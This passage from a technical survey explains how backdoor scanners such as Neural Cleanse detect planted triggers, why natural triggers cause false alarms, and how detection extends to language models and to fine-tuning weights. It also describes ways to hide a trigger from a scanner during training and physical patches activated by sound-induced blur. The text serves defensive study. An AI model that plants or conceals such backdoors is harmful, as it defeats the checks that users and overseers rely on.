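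The scanner then looks for an outlier. It takes the median of the patch sizes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of the smallest patch s is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

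Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, give a case in which the reconstructed trigger had a size of 4.49 for the planted class and an average of 53.76 for the others. They used their own reconstruction method, but the numbers show the kind of gap that Neural Cleanse looks for. Take three invented models with ten classes each, where the sizes in the first are close to theirs:

| Model | Smallest patch for each class | Median | MAD | Index |
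|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted backdoor | **4.5**, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 57, 60, 63 | 52.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| B: clean, one natural backdoor | **20**, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 57, 60, 63 | 52.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| C: planted backdoor, many natural ones | **9**, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 25, 30, 34, 40 | 20 | 9 | 0.8 |

The scanner correctly flags model A. It also flags model B, which nobody tampered with, because a small patch happens to be enough to make the model predict one class. Perhaps a few pixels that resemble a wing are enough for "aeroplane". The scanner passes model C, which has a small planted trigger, because the model's natural triggers are also small.

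Natural backdoors don't always cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models, it flagged none of the 50 clean ones and caught 93 of 100 with small stamped triggers. They believe it missed the others because it reconstructed natural features of a class instead of the trigger. Their own scanner starts from a universal adversarial perturbation and then concentrates it on the most important pixels. It caught 98 of the same 100 models. It also caught all 15 models whose trigger changed with each image, while Neural Cleanse caught none of them.

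*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as blends and warps. Later scanners such as FeatureRE therefore reconstruct the trigger in the model's internal features.

An attacker can also hide a small trigger from the scanner. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the Neural Cleanse search during training and trained the model to give the correct label whenever the search found a small patch. The scanner could then find only a large patch, as in a clean model. The backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. This training in effect made the model resist adversarial patches while preserving its response to the secret trigger.

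The optimised video trigger evaded detection for a different reason. According to Zhao, Ma and colleagues, the patches that Neural Cleanse reconstructed had much the same effect inside the network as the trigger itself, so the target class did not stand out.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Allowing a scanner to find larger triggers makes natural backdoors a bigger problem. *EX-RAY* (2021) addresses this by comparing the internal features that a reconstructed trigger uses with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the features are similar, the trigger is probably natural. One natural trigger for the class "jeans" looked like a pair of jeans. Adding this check to the ABS scanner cut false alarms from 20 to 4 in a test on composite triggers, from 17 to 3 on reflections and from 16 to 3 on hidden triggers. The check could still mistake a planted trigger for a natural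 one if it imitates the target class, as an optimised trigger may.

More recent work has not solved the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* hypothesises that a scanner's false-alarm rate may be related to natural weaknesses in clean models.

In language models, triggers are words. Tao and colleagues found that adding "tomatoes" changed a clean model's verdict on 90% of film reviews. A word that produces the target answer may therefore be a natural trigger rather than one an attacker planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search for planted triggers must exclude words naturally tied to the target answer. It adds that earlier methods had not shown that the triggers they reconstructed were the planted ones.

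*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. In one test, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the parameter changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all the backdoored models in that test. The training settings caused these false alarms, so natural triggers are not the only reason a scanner can confuse clean and tampered models. The evidence is also thin for Qwen, one of the three model families, because its threshold rests on a single clean model.

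If a search finds a small trigger that works, the model is vulnerable. Showing that somebody planted the trigger takes further evidence, such as a suspicious change in the parameters from an earlier version of the model or poisoned examples in the training data.

### Patches that wait for a signal

An adversarial patch, like a backdoor, can stay inactive until a signal arrives. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that does this without any change to the model. It is meant to affect only a car that the attacker chooses, whereas an ordinary roadside patch affects every passing car, so a test vehicle might discover it.

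The signal is sound. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the image, and sound at the right frequency can make those sensors report movement that isn't there. The camera then compensates for the false movement and blurs the picture in a predictable direction. Zhu and colleagues optimise the patch to produce the target label t in a blurred picture and to avoid it in a clear one:

minimise E[ −log pₜ(blurred) − λ · log(1 − pₜ(clear)) ]

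Here pₜ is the probability of the target label, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The average covers scenes, positions and transformations, as it does for the toaster sticker.

With 48 × 48 pixel patches, the attack succeeded 85.7% of the time on average across eight ImageNet classifiers. To count as a success, the classifier had to output the target label with the blur and behave normally without it. Results depended heavily on the target label. On Inception v3, patches for "traffic light" worked more than 99% of the time, but those for "trolleybus" almost never did. A backdoor attacker could have chosen either label, but this attack could use only what the network had already learned.

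The patch also rarely activated under other kinds of blur. In one test, blur of the intended strength and direction activated it 97% of the time, but blur at half that strength did so only 5% of the time, and blur in three other directions never did. Simulated blur from normal driving did not activate it either. In tests on a real vehicle with object detectors, the attack worked from up to about 6 metres away.

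*PatchBackdoor* (2023) describes an attack in which a patch stays in the camera's view all the time but leaves the model's answers unchanged until a separate trigger appears. The attacker changes neither the training data nor the parameters, so defences that inspect those cannot detect the attack. Most patch defences don't apply either, because they rely on a patch changing the answer whenever it is present.

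Both attacks behave like backdoors, but they exploit models that nobody has tampered with. It therefore makes sense to call them adversarial patches and to reserve "planted backdoor" for cases where the attacker changed the training or the model. The distinction also affects defense, because replacing a tampered model with a clean one removes a planted backdoor but may not stop TPatch, which would have to be physically removed from the road.

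### Visibility in the two fields

Research on both patches and backdoors has moved away from the rule that an attack must be imperceptible. Tao and colleagues define human perception stability as requiring only that the change preserve the content, and they call this weaker than imperceptibility. A conspicuous patch beside an object and an obvious colour filter can both meet this standard.

An attack is easier to disguise as something ordinary with a backdoor trigger than with an adversarial patch. Disguising a patch restricts the pixels that the optimisation can use, which is why the peace-sign patch of Brown and colleagues had to be so large. A backdoor attacker can pick an ordinary object, such as a pair of glasses, and train the model to respond to it. But the backdoor attacker may also have to hide the poisoned training images, whereas a patch attacker has none to hide.

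Tao and colleagues treat a smaller trigger as harder for people to notice, but Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by looking for unusually small triggers. It may flag a single-pixel trigger as a clear outlier even if a person might not notice it, and it may fail to detect a plainly visible colour filter because no small patch reproduces the filter's effect. Making a trigger smaller can therefore hide it from people but expose it to software, so a size limit isn't a reliable measure of stealth in general.
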